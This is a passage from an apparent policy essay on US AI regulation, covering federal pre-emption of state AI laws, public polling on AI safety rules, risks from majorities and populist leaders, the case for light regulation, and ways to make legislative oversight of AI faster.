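The stronger clause could still do harm. A Director could time a 30-day delay to spoil a company's share offering, or exaggerate a test result that the public cannot see. A judge who could examine the test would help against exaggeration but would act too late to protect the share offering. The clause also does not cover models that a lab uses only internally. A bill by Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs would cover broad internal use, according to Kornbluh. That would close the gap but give officials a reason to look much further into a company's work. Judges may also defer to the government on security whatever the statute says, as most of the D.C. Circuit panel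 did over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

### States against Washington

American states have passed most of the country's AI safety law, and the federal government has tried several times to stop them. Congress can override state laws by passing its own, which lawyers call pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. By November Republican lawmakers were circulating a new version of the ban, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

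The privacy group EPIC has opposed every such move since then. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's position that neither the president nor a federal agency can erase state AI laws. EPIC is right that an executive order alone cannot repeal a state statute, but an agency can sometimes override state law, though only with authority from Congress.

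Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan offered a bipartisan compromise in June 2026. Their draft would have set federal rules and pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The bill they introduced, the FRONTIER Act, follows the state disclosure laws closely and adds an emergency power to shut models down. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, points out that it would pre-empt the states permanently and leave enforcement to one official appointed by the Commerce Secretary. Nobody else could enforce the law if that official chose not to.

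The Beyer-Jacobs bill would instead set a minimum that states could exceed. This design does much better on the test for authoritarian drift, because if one government ignores citizens, they can turn to another.

Supporters of pre-emption also have a democratic argument. Texans use models shaped by California's rules but cannot vote in California. Companies may also struggle with fifty sets of requirements, though the main state laws on frontier models are similar enough that this is not yet much of a problem. An essay from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) replies that blocking state safety laws makes sense only if Congress is likely to pass something better, and that the average proposal in Congress is worse. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, goes further and argues that unless Congress acts, states have a moral duty to protect their citizens.

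The November elections changed the bargaining over federal pre-emption of state AI laws more than the law itself. Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January, and Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive, though they think a federal standard has become possible. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Before the election, LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* explained that Republicans would have to offer Democrats some real safety rules in exchange for pre-emption. Now Democrats need Republican support. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that any bill must survive a veto by Trump, and overriding one takes two-thirds of both chambers.

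A deal is possible. In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill, according to sources cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. In *AI policy window*, OpenAI asks for mandatory national rules and says it will support state legislation until Congress acts. In early December, the state laws still stood and Congress had passed nothing to replace them.

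### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans want more regulation than they have, but the size of the majority depends on the question.

- Gallup asked 3,128 adults in spring 2025 to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed.
- The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause, surveyed 2,000 adults that autumn. 64% said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it.
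- In a 2026 Wall Street Journal poll that Austin cites, 57% favoured immediate federal regulation, and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place.
- In a Quinnipiac poll, also cited by Austin, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

Austin does not give the sample sizes for the last two polls, but national polls usually question between 1,000 and 2,000 people, which gives a margin of error of two or three percentage points. The wording of the questions matters more. The Journal's question about a pause combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike because of noise and electricity bills, so some of the 63% may not have been thinking about AI safety.

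The Gallup and Quinnipiac questions mentioned slower AI development, but people may answer differently when a question names a more specific drawback. A commenter on freedomandutility's *Technocracy vs populism* (2021) mentions a Reuters poll in which nearly 70% of Americans wanted "aggressive" action on climate change, but only a third would pay $100 a year in extra tax for it. Support for a pause might fall similarly if the question mentioned delays to cancer drugs or China taking the lead in AI. The polls are good evidence that Americans would accept safety rules, but weaker evidence of how long they would tolerate a halt.

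### When the danger comes from the majority

Public control can also be oppressive. In March 1942, a few months after Pearl Harbor, a national poll found that 93% of Americans approved of moving Japanese immigrants who were not citizens away from the Pacific coast, and 59% approved of moving American citizens of Japanese descent. The government cited an emergency and detained about 120,000 people, most of them citizens. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the coast.

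After a serious AI attack, a frightened majority might support scanning everyone's chatbot conversations or banning foreign-born researchers from AI labs. Preventing such measures requires rights that a majority cannot easily remove and judges willing to enforce them during the emergency. More deliberation and better polls would not necessarily be enough.

A leader can also claim the majority's authority without its agreement. *What Is Populism?* (2016), by the political theorist Jan-Werner Müller, defines populists as politicians who claim that they alone represent the real people and that anyone who opposes them is illegitimate. In September Trump threatened the labs with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI down. He had won an election, but most people in the Journal's poll wanted a pause. The best protection against such a claim is to require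 the leader to win a vote in a legislature where opponents can speak.

The pseudonymous post *Technocracy vs populism* argues that experts may serve their own interests and rely on too narrow a range of moral views, while the public is more likely to get the facts wrong. One commenter thinks history mostly favours the experts and cites William Wilberforce, who led the parliamentary campaign against the slave trade. This is a poor example, because nearly 400,000 ordinary Britons signed petitions against the trade in 1792, but Parliament did not abolish it until 1807.

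### The case for light regulation

People who fear both experts and majorities might prefer to give the government less power over AI. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, describes a version of this view that Adam Thierer calls "permissionless innovation". Under this approach, the government would enforce existing laws, such as those against fraud, and encourage industry to regulate itself. Officials would have no power to block a model, so they could not abuse that power.

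Delay can also lead to deaths. Congress considered a national law for driverless cars in 2017 but never passed it. The R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* argues that introducing the cars sooner would have saved many people. This is clearer now than it was then. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and a law that put thousands of similar cars on the road that year might have caused deaths before it prevented any.

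Lorica (2026), a sceptic of new rules, asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* what a ban on self-improving AI would prohibit. Lab engineers already use AI to improve their training software, and a vague ban could cover that work or nothing at all. But he supports security requirements, outside testing and reports of serious incidents, and thinks short delays for safety tests are a reasonable compromise.

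Light regulation leaves companies with whatever power the government gives up, which weakens the case for it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate tests and incident reports. Austin notes that they modelled it on FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulator, but a federal agency supervises FINRA and nobody supervises the new authority. Existing law also applies mostly after harm has occurred. A family can sue over a death, but a lawsuit cannot undo the release of a model that helps someone start a pandemic.

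### Faster democratic action

The main practical argument for leaving AI to executives and presidents is that legislatures are too slow. Agencies can be slow as well. Caputo cites a recent American air pollution rule in which changing one number took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation. He suggests AI could help courts and Congress search such records for the assumptions that matter, though they would need to check that the AI had not missed any or picked up the preferences of the lab that built it.

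Kornbluh wants Congress to write specific duties and deadlines into the statute, with default rules that take effect automatically if an agency misses a deadline. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984, when it banned dumping untreated waste on land from fixed dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency had set treatment standards by then. This gave chemical companies, which normally gained from delay, a reason to want the rules on time.

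If the default after a missed deadline were to ban all new frontier AI models, or to allow them all, a government that wanted that outcome could get it by doing nothing. A safer default would be a modest set of tests written into the statute, which would apply until the agency produced something better.

Kornbluh would also let citizens and state attorneys general sue to enforce the rules, so that a captured federal agency could not quietly drop them. Such suits could become a nuisance, and a hostile attorney general could sue for political reasons, but a judge would hear each case in public.

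Legislators can also decide some cases one at a time. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* begins with the problem that Congress cannot foresee every choice in building government AI. Its title refers to the Senate's power to approve a president's appointments. Senators question and vote on each nominee rather than writing rules in advance for every possible judge or general, and they could review an AI system the same way before the Pentagon gave it control of weapons.
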